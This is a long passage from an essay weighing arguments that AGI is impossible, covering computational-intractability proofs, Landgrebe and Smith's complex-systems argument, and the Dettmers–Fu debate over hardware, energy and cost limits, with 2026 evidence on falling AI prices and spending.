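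Text is another example, if we treat the beginning of a sentence as the situation and the next word as the behaviour. A word picked at random from a dictionary would rarely fit, but language models nearly always pick one that a person might have written. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that any AI produced in practice must fail to meet even their low standard, which is plainly wrong for this part of human behaviour. They could reply that the beginning of a sentence is a simple situation, and that the difficulty appears as situations become more complex. That may be so, but the theorem does not establish how complex they would have to be.

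Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia theorem to declaring a particular case of SAT intractable because SAT is NP-hard, without checking whether that case is an instance of 2-SAT. He claims only that nobody has shown that human behaviour is hard to learn, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is easy.

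Learning methods differ in which patterns they learn easily, and computer scientists call this a method's inductive bias. The network that learned ImageNet checked for the same features everywhere in a picture, which makes sense because a leopard in the left corner looks much like one in the right. No bias suits every distribution, but a method's bias only has to suit the distribution it must learn. Children learn to behave as people do within a couple of decades, and the structure they are born with presumably helps. No theorem rules out engineers finding an equally good starting point for AGI, though they may never find one.

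Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a similar contrast between the worst cases and the cases people care about. A proof that P = NP would mean computers could quickly find any solution they can quickly check, which would be enormously useful but would break most modern encryption. According to the post, AI and other advances now provide most of the benefits while encryption remains secure. This is possible because cryptographers try to remove any pattern an attacker could use, while nobody designed photographs or conversation to be hard to learn.

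### Could the proof be repaired?

Van Rooij and colleagues could try to defend their theorem by arguing that human behaviour includes almost everything, because a person with enough time, pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm. Some of those algorithms, such as those used for encryption, produce outputs that no method could learn to predict from examples.

Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. People cannot carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, and if the data includes what they write on paper, the task may be much easier to learn. If the data leaves out that writing, the task may be unfair. Suppose someone encrypts messages with a secret list of random numbers. Neither a machine nor another person could predict the results without the list, so the machine's failure would not show whether it can match people. A machine that has the list can do the encryption. People may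 also use mostly algorithms that already exist as computer code, which a learning system could find in its training data.

In 2026 Guerzhoy added an argument from evolution. If no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language, it is strange that the Earth has produced some. Someone who believes that no process can do this must either doubt that P ≠ NP or accept that something exponentially unlikely happened here. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe makes the second option less absurd. The argument also has little force against the original paper, which is about the next few decades, because evolution took billions of years.

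The objection has more force against van Rooij and Guest's later claims. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they repeat that training AI to reach human-level cognition is intractable, and write that the sun will die before people create AGI this way. The sun has roughly five billion years left, which is longer than life on Earth took to produce people. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University news item about the article, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

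Van Rooij and Guest do not answer Guerzhoy's objection in the article, but they did soften one sentence. The preprint says that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition reliably, and the journal version says that they "cannot realistically" do so reliably across domains. A summary of an earlier talk by van Rooij, in Neerlandistiek (2024), also states the theorem more cautiously, saying that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But this qualification concerns the programs that Dr Ingenia may consider, whereas Guerzhoy's objection is about the behaviour they have to imitate.

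### What a valid proof would need

A valid proof that AGI is impossible would first have to define AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" AI together, but they are different goals. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it often played moves that surprised grandmasters. Similarly, an AGI would need to do what people can do, but it would not have to imitate them or learn from records of their behaviour.

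The proof would also have to define mathematically which distributions are possible. Including only the actual distribution of human behaviour would be too narrow. If a human-like program exists, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then one possible "learning method" is to ignore the data and print that program. This takes very little time, although nobody knows how to write the method. Complexity theory is about whether a fast method exists, not whether people can discover it, so a proof about one fixed distribution would fail. Allowing every distribution that a fast program can generate is too broad, as the ImageNet example shows. The proof would need a set in between, made up of the distributions that could, as far as engineers know, describe human behaviour.

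The proof would then have to reduce a known hard problem to learning from *that* set. The hard cases would have to involve abilities that people have, and the proof would have to cover learning methods with any amount of useful structure built in. It would still depend on P ≠ NP or a similar unproven assumption.

Even if a task is proved intractable in general, the hardness might appear only in situations more complex than people ever face. Computers beat every human player at ordinary chess without playing perfectly, even though perfect play becomes intractable as the board grows. A proof that AGI is impossible would have to show that no program could feasibly handle problems of the size people solve, even if it made as many mistakes as they do.

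All this would rule out only AGI trained on examples. A proof that AGI is impossible would also have to cover brain emulation, hand-designed programs, and methods nobody has thought of. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone formally proves that such a system is possible.

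## Is human intelligence too complex to model?

A proof about learning from examples leaves open other ways of building AGI. Landgrebe and Smith intend their impossibility argument, the fullest to date, to rule out every kind of software, including kinds nobody has invented. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they write that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. The second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), they had drawn the line even lower, at bees.

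Both expect narrow AI to bring great benefits, and Landgrebe founded a company that sells AI systems for jobs such as processing insurance claims. As materialists, they accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. They deny only that people can use those laws to build a model of the brain that a computer could run.

### From complex systems to impossibility

Slightly simplified, the argument in the book runs:

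1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nerves that do our thinking.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
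6. So AGI is impossible.

This argument does not depend on how fast computers are. Computers run algorithms, and Landgrebe and Smith regard every algorithm as an implementation of a mathematical model. If nobody can supply the right model, a faster computer cannot make up for its absence.

In this theory, "complex" has a special sense. Complex systems are contrasted with *logic systems*, whose behaviour people can predict from equations, however many parts they have. *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, a summary of the theory by the Swiss university USI, gives the planets and a combustion engine as examples of logic systems, and the human mind, the climate, the stock market and living organisms as examples of complex ones.

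The 2021 paper focuses on three properties of complex systems. First, the variables that describe them change. A child who learns to swim acquires a new kind of behaviour, but a mathematical model starts with a fixed list of variables. Second, their behaviour depends on context. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland (2024) accepts the argument and repeats the book's example of a pause in conversation. The right length depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, and whether one of them has just looked at his phone. Third, complex systems are non-ergodic, a term that needs more explanation.

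Step 4 describes science today fairly well. Fjelland reports that nobody has a complete mathematical model of even the most primitive single-celled organism, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. Landgrebe and Smith point out that a standard 1,696-page neuroscience textbook contains almost no mathematics.

### A gamble that grows and shrinks

A process is ergodic if watching one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling one die a million times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling a million dice once.

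For a process that is not ergodic, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Across many players, the average growth factor is

**(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05**

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which makes the growth factor per round

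**√0.9 ≈ 0.949**

so this player loses about 5% a round.

Suppose four players start with $100 each, and each gets a different one of the four equally likely results of two rounds. They end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,000, but someone with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all the expected wealth, and only about one player in seven is ahead.

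The gamble shows that an average over many cases can be a very poor guide to what will happen in one of them. That doesn't make a non-ergodic process impossible to model, since the two multipliers and the coin are a complete model of this one. The process even has an ergodic quantity, the change in the logarithm of a player's wealth. Each round, that change is one of the same two amounts, so its average over time is the same as its average across players.

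Some non-ergodic processes are easy to learn. If a mint makes half its coins with two heads and half with two tails, tossing all of them once gives 50% heads, but tossing any one of them forever gives either 100% heads or none. The process is non-ergodic because these averages differ, yet a single toss of a coin reveals all its future results. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that Peters's simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. Other properties of the brain, such as its changing variables, must therefore also make it hard to model.

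### What training can guarantee

Landgrebe and Smith use non-ergodicity mainly against machine learning. Engineers train a program *f* on *n* examples, each consisting of an input *xᵢ* and a right answer *yᵢ*. A penalty ℓ measures how wrong each of the program's answers is, and training tries to make the average penalty small:

**training error = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*xₙ*), *yₙ*)]**

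Engineers want a low expected penalty on *new* cases. A low error on the training examples, confirmed on examples held back from training, is good evidence of this if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the distribution changes, a low error on the old cases does not guarantee a low penalty on the new ones. For example, a program that learned to price American houses from sales between 2000 and 2006 might have priced other sales from those years very well and sales in 2009 badly. Landgrebe and Smith think that intelligent behaviour and its surroundings always change in this way, so no training data can be adequate.

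They make the same claim about conversation, arguing that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, so no collection of recordings could be a representative sample. The same is true of photographs, but networks learned to label those by exploiting their structure, because the number of possibilities matters much less than how much they have in common.

"Guarantees nothing" is also too strong when the change is small. Suppose a program makes mistakes in 5% of cases like those it was trained on, and 98 out of every 100 new cases are of that kind. Even if it gets the other two wrong, it will make mistakes in at most 6.9% of new cases on average. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that in an open world nobody knows beforehand how large the unfamiliar share will be. That is true, and it means there is no guarantee, but the program may still work.

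Weather forecasting is a good test of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because the weather is one of their standard examples of a complex system. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, a program trained on almost four decades of weather data. In its developers' tests, it beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of measures, up to ten days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith are right that such models have limits, since nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular street a month from now. But a model trained on a complex system's past can be very useful within those limits.

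Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars in his reply, published in a 2024 symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*. The book says such cars need the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have that reliability either. Self-driving cars might have kinds of accident that people never have, but he thinks the important comparison is the total number of serious accidents.

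Landgrebe and Smith have also made a testable prediction. Their 2019 paper, *There is no general AI*, is subtitled "Why Turing machines cannot pass the Turing test". In that test, a judge converses in writing and has to tell a machine from a person. In their 2021 paper, they add that a model trained on recorded conversations will soon fail in a way that shows it can't meet basic human expectations. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character. The judges took the model for the person 73% of the time.

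The experiment is strong evidence against the reason behind the prediction, which was that recorded conversations are never adequate training material. It doesn't refute the whole prediction, because five minutes is short and language models still make mistakes that no sensible person would make.

### People have only the past to learn from too

If a changing world defeats any system that learns from the past, it is hard to see how people manage. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024), another paper from the symposium, examines an argument that Simon finds in Landgrebe and Smith's work. The argument is that people cope with complex systems, but a computer could do so only by modelling them adequately, which is impossible, so the brain is not a computer.

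Simon objects that "cope" has two meanings. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of the weather or the stock market, people don't cope. They pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, lose their savings on shares and accidentally offend their friends. If it only means getting by with rules of thumb, people do cope, but a computer may be able to do that too.

Landgrebe and Smith agree that this argument fails, but deny making it. They say people evolved to cope with an environment full of overlapping complex systems, and their definition of intelligence requires doing so without preparation.

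Even when a situation is new to people, they are usually well prepared for its parts. In the spring of 2020 few Europeans had lived through a lockdown, but they already knew how to cook, queue and telephone their grandparents. Arithmetic, gravity and the need for sleep hadn't changed. A machine could use the same regularities. A changing world is therefore a special problem for machines only if brains handle novelty in a way no program could match. Landgrebe and Smith believe that brains do, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics of ergodicity, which applies equally to the surroundings of people and machines.

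The second edition adds an argument about practical intelligence, the know-how that people use without thinking about it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could ever supply training data for this know-how, because people aren't conscious of using it. But a machine could learn to balance a bicycle from recordings of people riding, or from repeated attempts in a simulator, without a cyclist having to explain how to do it.

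### Does an AGI have to be a model of a person?

Step 2 is the claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human system. But the book's own definition of AGI includes any AI that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do, however it works. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder could be long enough, even though a rocket can get there without one.

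Rapaport also argues that thinking requires incomplete models. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would only be distracted from flying the balloon. Landgrebe and Smith answer that he has misread them, because their argument does not require a perfect model. They say nobody can model, at any level of exactness, how a foraging parrot masters a new situation. This is a fair correction, but engineers may be able to build a machine that does this as well as a parrot without being able to explain how the parrot does it, just as they built AlphaZero without a model of how grandmasters think.

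Rapaport asked what turbulence, one of the book's main examples of complexity, has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain's blood vessels are full of turbulence and that electric currents spread through the brain in patterns that resemble it. But in a footnote to their 2021 paper, they say that a steam engine is a complex system if one considers how energy dissipates in its boiler, and a logic system if one considers only its main function. An engineer can predict how the pistons will move without following every swirl of steam. A brain might likewise be chaotic in its details but much more regular in the respects that matter for thinking, although nobody has yet shown that it is.

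Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, because disturbing even part of the system, as intoxication does, impairs the behaviour. The example shows that a brain depends on its chemistry, but a different machine might do the same work without that chemistry, as a dialysis machine filters blood without kidney cells.

Simon distinguishes between predicting what one particular thing will do and producing another thing of the same kind. Meteorologists can't predict days ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. He also compares AGI to the drum machines of the 1980s, which couldn't reproduce a human drummer's tiny variations in timing but still made music.

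Landgrebe and Smith respond that making a logic system's output resemble a complex system's "to some extent" does not create a complex system. They add that no machine will ever look after young children in a playground or give a heckler a witty reply. The first point is correct, but an AGI doesn't have to be a complex system. The second is a prediction about ability, and language models can already write a decent reply to a heckler, though few parents would trust a machine to look after children in a playground. We can't tell from the difference between logic and complex systems how closely the output of one could come to resemble the other's.

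### Present mathematics or any mathematics?

The 2021 paper says nobody can engineer the necessary machine "using the mathematics which exists today". It allows that new methods might appear if mathematics and physics were fundamentally changed. The book goes further and compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. It says that modelling the mind would take discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that such an advance would never be possible.

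Rapaport says "cannot" could mean either that nobody *knows* a mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that no such method can *exist*. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. Their book's standard for mathematical impossibility is Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such an algorithm exists, and Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. The opinions of two great physicists are worth taking seriously, but Landgrebe and Smith also have no physical law that rules out every such method, as the conservation of energy rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine.

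Rapaport also notes that the book relies on a textbook by Stefan Thurner and colleagues that calls complex systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the textbook describes lawful processes in nature, not computer programs, and that people can't work out those laws in full.

They trace this limit to human biology, arguing that our mathematical abilities extend only to regularities and that complex systems are irregular. But mathematics describes some irregular things very well. Nobody can predict when a particular uranium atom will decay, yet physicists can predict very accurately how much of a lump will be left in a million years. An exact formula is also often unnecessary. Simon points out that there is no general formula for the paths of three or more bodies that attract one another, but NASA still hit an asteroid 160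 metres wide from seven million miles away.

Landgrebe and Smith may be right that the human brain has a mathematical limit of this kind. To show it, they would need evidence about the brain, not just a list of problems mathematicians have failed to solve. A limit on human mathematicians also might not apply to AI systems, which have recently proved theorems that people had tried to prove for decades.

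### Making things without a model

People often make complex things they can't model. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and farmers bred sheepdogs without a mathematical model of one. In *What is a machine?*, Schulz and Hastings apply this idea to AGI. They agree with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody could engineer a copy of the brain from a complete design. But they argue that evolution produced intelligence without a design, and that people might build machines that copy themselves with small variations, so that intelligence could evolve in them by natural selection.

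Schulz and Hastings offer a thought experiment in which an ancient civilisation of inorganic beings manufactured the first bacteria, some of which drifted to Earth. Humans would then be the descendants of machines. They think this scenario highly improbable and expect evolving intelligent machines to take a very long time. That would be a good reason not to expect AGI soon, but Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is impossible by any route.

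Landgrebe and Smith answer that a machine can't evolve in the required sense, because engineers build it from a model with a fixed set of variables. In the same reply, they say that no mathematical model describes how friction slows a car's tyres, and that the scheme for testing a machine doesn't have to be mathematical. So engineers can evidently rely on a part they understand only through testing.

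Training a neural network is also partly a way of making something without first understanding it. Engineers choose a structure and a procedure for reducing errors, and the procedure sets billions of numbers that nobody could work out by hand. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the result is still a mathematical model, in effect a very long equation. But step 3 seems to require a theory of human conversation, and engineers produced a program that converses without one. The unpredictability of brains doesn't settle whether the same method can produce every other ability an educated adult has.

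## Do energy and hardware limits rule AGI out?

Even if engineers knew what program an AGI should run, they would need enough chips and electricity to run it. In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in the essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen" that the physical limits of computing rule it out. Later that month Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, replied with "Yes, AGI Can Happen".

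Dettmers opens by complaining of "very sloppy thinking" among believers in AGI, who he says repeat one another's ideas in an echo chamber around San Francisco. But the rest of his case starts from premises about memory, chips and cost, which anyone can check. (He later wrote that an AI model had produced over 95% of the text from his dictation.)

### The cost of moving data

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them from memory. Dettmers argues that smaller transistors have made multiplication very efficient but have helped much less with fetching, because the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. Chips therefore keep a small, fast memory beside the circuits that do arithmetic, and larger, slower ones further away. These memories all use the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel. Engineers could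 easily fit far more arithmetic circuits on a chip, he says, but they couldn't supply those circuits with data fast enough to make them useful.

The square law holds for the delay along a plain wire, although engineers can reduce the delay by adding amplifiers. The general point is sound. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, for example, can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but it can read only about 3.35 trillion such numbers a second from its main memory. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, it has to use each number about 600 times.

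When a language model answers one person, the chip uses each of the model's stored numbers for only one multiplication and one addition per word or piece of a word. Reading the numbers from memory takes much longer than this arithmetic, so the arithmetic circuits are busy only about 0.3% of the time. If the chip answers 300 people at once, it can read each number once and use it for all of them, which in theory keeps the circuits fully busy. In practice, the chip must also store a separate record of each conversation and read each record for that conversation alone.

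### Diminishing returns

Dettmers's second premise is that AI chips "will no longer improve meaningfully". He thinks performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features engineers could add only once, such as faster memory and numbers stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles a chip's speed, as does going from 8 to 4. But only two halvings remain below 4 bits, and models usually lose accuracy at that precision. He expects improvements in the connections between chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

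He is right that number formats can't keep getting shorter, but "peaked" is too strong if we measure by energy instead of money. At the same 16-bit precision, Nvidia's H100 does more than three times as many operations per joule as its V100 from 2017.

His third premise is that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. If every tenfold increase in computing adds five points to a model's score, going from 60 to 70 points takes 100 times as much computing, and going from 60 to 80 takes 10,000 times as much. Dettmers says that chips used to improve fast enough to cancel out this growth, so companies got steady progress for roughly steady spending. Now they have to pay for the whole increase. In December 2025, he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

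*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) warned that deep learning could be constrained by its need for computing power, as the first neural networks had been. However, it found that the computing power needed was growing faster than the theoretical minimum, which suggests that better methods could need substantially less.

Concluding from these premises that "AGI will not happen" also requires knowing how far away AGI is. In the example above, companies could afford to build AGI if it took 70 points, but if it took 100, they would need 100 million times as much computing and probably couldn't afford it. Dettmers doesn't estimate the distance. He shows that each step takes more computing than the last, which would be true however far away AGI was.

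Dettmers also has to rule out more efficient ways to reach AGI. He calls the transformer, the design behind today's language models, "close to physically optimal" because it combines nearby and distant information in about the simplest possible way. But it may be the best design for present chips without being the most efficient one physics allows. In a LessWrong comment, posting as tim_dettmers, he himself said that the brain's computation is many orders of magnitude denser than that of any classical computer people will ever be able to design. His essay also mentions two small Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models came close to the leading ones without vast resources. Their results are a good reason to doubt the value of enormous data centres, but they also suggest that better software can partly substitute for more hardware.

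If all three premises are true, they affect whether AGI is "affordable" or "near", the last two grades of possibility, but not whether it is computable or tractable.

### Physical work

Dettmers defines AGI more broadly than most companies pursuing it. He says it must do everything people can do, including physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. He expects robots to have a limited impact for three reasons. Recordings of physical tasks are expensive to collect, and robots need huge numbers of them. Factories already have specialised machines that are faster and more precise than a general-purpose robot would be. The tasks that remain, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts or unloading a dishwasher, are mostly not worth automating.

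The first of these is about what robots could do, and the other two are about whether anyone would buy them. A robot that could unload any dishwasher would have that ability even if every customer preferred to spend two minutes doing it by hand. Dettmers himself expects that a robot may be able to fold laundry, though badly, within a couple of years.

The cost of data is a good reason to expect physical skills to come later than mental ones. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly forecasts that in science, physical research and development will have advanced proportionally less than digital work by the end of the decade. But slow progress in robotics would delay Dettmers's kind of AGI, not necessarily the purely mental kind meant here.

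### How much computing power goes unused?

Fu's main reply is that engineers are nowhere near using all the computing power they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his essay, leading companies often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity when training a model and often less than 10% when running one. Fu's figures need checking because he is a vice-president at Together AI, which sells computing power and benefits if people believe more computing will bring better AI.

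Public information about two models supports the training figure. In a passage that Nesov quotes, Meta announced that each chip training its Llama 4 Behemoth model achieved 390 trillion operations a second. The peak for an H100 at the same 8-bit precision is 1,979 trillion, so Meta was using about 20% of that peak.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for anyone to work out the percentage:

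1. For each word or piece of a word, V3 uses 37 billion of its stored numbers.
2. Training takes about six operations for each of those numbers.
3. The main training run covered 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
4. It took 2.66 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds.
5. Each chip therefore did about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly 17% of its 8-bit peak.

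The percentage depends on which peak you choose. The H100's 16-bit peak is half as high, so Meta's result would be 39% of that, and DeepSeek did part of its work in 16 bits. Fu's lower figure for running models is plausible too, because a chip serving only a few people does little arithmetic with each number it reads.

These figures show that present chips could do more useful computing, but the possible gain is smaller than it seems. Going from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computing by five, and nobody expects to reach 100%. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that the computing used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, even a fivefold gain would equal only about 14 months of growth.

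Much of the capacity is also unused because the arithmetic circuits are waiting for data, the problem Dettmers describes. Software can reduce this waiting. Fu helped develop FlashAttention, which performs one of the transformer's main operations with far fewer trips to memory and the same result. Fu also sees room for gains from training with 4-bit numbers. Dettmers counts 4-bit precision as the last of the one-off improvements, so they partly disagree about how much of that improvement remains.

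Fu also argues that the models of 2025 were a "lagging indicator", because companies had trained them on older hardware. Clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest chips had hardly begun to produce models. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 episode of The MAD Podcast, the two men discussed their essays and agreed that AI agents were already useful. They ended by considering the prospect of smaller, specialised models and designs beyond the standard transformer, neither of which requires chips to keep improving.

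### How much energy does thinking need?

Physics does set a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without keeping any record of what was there. The minimum heat is

**E = kT ln 2**

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

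The brain probably erases far fewer bits than Landauer's bound would allow for the power it uses, since reliable signals that travel any distance take much more energy than the minimum. The bound also doesn't limit every kind of computing. In principle, a machine could avoid most erasing by computing reversibly, which means keeping enough information to run each step backwards.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. An H100 uses about 700 watts to do roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, but a single multiplication erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold with the present kind of technology and about a millionfold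 if they approached the bound. Its estimate that better software could add another factor of about a trillion is much more speculative.

*Brain Efficiency*, a long post on the physics of brains and computers, raises the possibility that brains are already highly efficient. If so, AGI would need roughly as much computing power as a brain, and engineers might never build one that runs on much less than 20 watts. But the brain already achieves general intelligence on 20 watts, so this would only limit how far a machine could improve on it.

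In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing a machine would need to match the brain's performance on tasks. One of his methods starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total. If a computer needs between one and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it must perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

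The table shows what these amounts would require, assuming H100s run at 20% of their 16-bit capacity and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Operations per second | Chips | Power for the chips | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | A twentieth of one | 35 watts | Less than a cent |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 | 3.5 kilowatts | 35 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | 500 | 350 kilowatts | $35 |
| 10²¹ | 5 million | 3.5 gigawatts | $350,000 |

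At Carlsmith's central estimate, an AGI would cost less to power than a person costs to employ. At the top of the range, it would use about as much electricity as a large city. A government or a very rich company could run one, but it would be too expensive to use for office work. The table excludes the price of the chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

It also leaves out memory, where Dettmers's argument is stronger. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 terabytes, which would fill the main memory of about 1,250 H100s. A machine that had to copy the brain this closely would need far more than five chips, even if five could do the arithmetic. Nobody knows whether an AGI would have to store that much. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a much smaller machine, a gaming PC from 2023.

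Carlsmith's estimated range reflects what was known at the time, and it covers only the computing needed to *run* such a system. Training the system, or finding out how to build it, could take far more.

Dettmers argued in his LessWrong comment that silicon packed as densely as a brain would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture it. If so, an AGI on chips will always be bulkier and use more power than a human brain. As with Thagard's argument from energy, this affects how much an AGI costs to run, not whether one is possible.

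### Costs and spending in 2026

Dettmers suggested in 2025 that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, but there was none in 2026, when models went from under 1% to over 60% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. His forecast about scaling could still come true, because his "one, maybe two" years run until the end of 2027. Fu's expectation about new hardware has held up better so far. Huang's figure of more than 100,000 Nvidia chips for GPT-6 Astra is consistent with it, although this doesn't show how much of the 2026 improvement came from the chips.

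Meanwhile, the cost of achieving a given result has fallen fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

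They found this was about six times as fast as the historical fall in the price of computing, so cheaper chips can't explain most of it. Even if Dettmers is right that chips have stopped improving, better software and smaller models could still have sharply cut the price of a given ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports a similar trend in hardware, where the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less.

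How fast prices fall is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold and 25-fold a year for two mathematics tests. Roodman and Bye estimate that the fall slows from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, a job that costs $1,000 would cost $213 after a year and $45 after two. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the comparison with computing uses figures only up to 2001. One reader commented that investors are subsidising AI companies, so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

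Another reader objected that a test score leaves out much of the cost of real work, such as failed attempts and the time people spend checking results. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, partly addresses this. Redwood found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete kept doubling about every three months, even when counting only systems that stayed within strict cost limits. But it warns that the systems may have succeeded mostly on the cheaper tasks of each length.

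Falling prices mainly show that existing AI abilities are getting cheaper. Developing new ones still takes rapidly growing sums, as Dettmers predicted. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that this spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would rise from about $40 billion a year now to more than $10 trillion within four years, about a third of current annual US output. Dettmers is therefore right that the pace can't last, however chips develop.

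AI progress can continue even if growth in computing slows. *AI and Compute* estimated that, given the number of chips available in the cloud, the growth rate of the 2010s would become unsustainable in December 2025, or in December 2026 if there were ten times as many chips as assumed. Growth did slow, from roughly elevenfold a year to about fourfold, but models continued to improve.

Electricity and building permits may limit growth before the physics of chips does. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in the autumn of 2026, about 17 times the power in the last row of the table. It expected companies to add 50 gigawatts in 2027 but was less sure about 2028, mainly because Texas might prolong a freeze on permits. Such a freeze could delay AGI by years if AGI needs data centres on that scale, but Texas could lift it.

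## What do the AI systems of 2026 show about feasibility?

Working systems provide more direct evidence of what machines can do than arguments from physics, mathematics or cost. If a machine already has an ability, we know that the ability is possible for machines and that somebody could afford to build one that has it. However, this applies only to abilities a system has shown, and much of the evidence comes from companies that profit when it impresses people.

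The weight such an announcement deserves depends on how easily the company could have made it if it weren't true. An executive can say that AGI is near whether or not it is, but nobody can write a valid proof of a false mathematical statement. The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how much trust they require, from least to most.

| Evidence | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|
| A proof that a program has checked | That the formal statement matches the claim, and that an AI found the proof |
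| An outsider's test on unseen tasks | That the tasks stayed secret and the testers marked them fairly |
| A company's own test scores | That the company chose, ran and reported the tests fairly |
| An executive's impression | The executive's judgement and honesty |

### Proofs that a program can check

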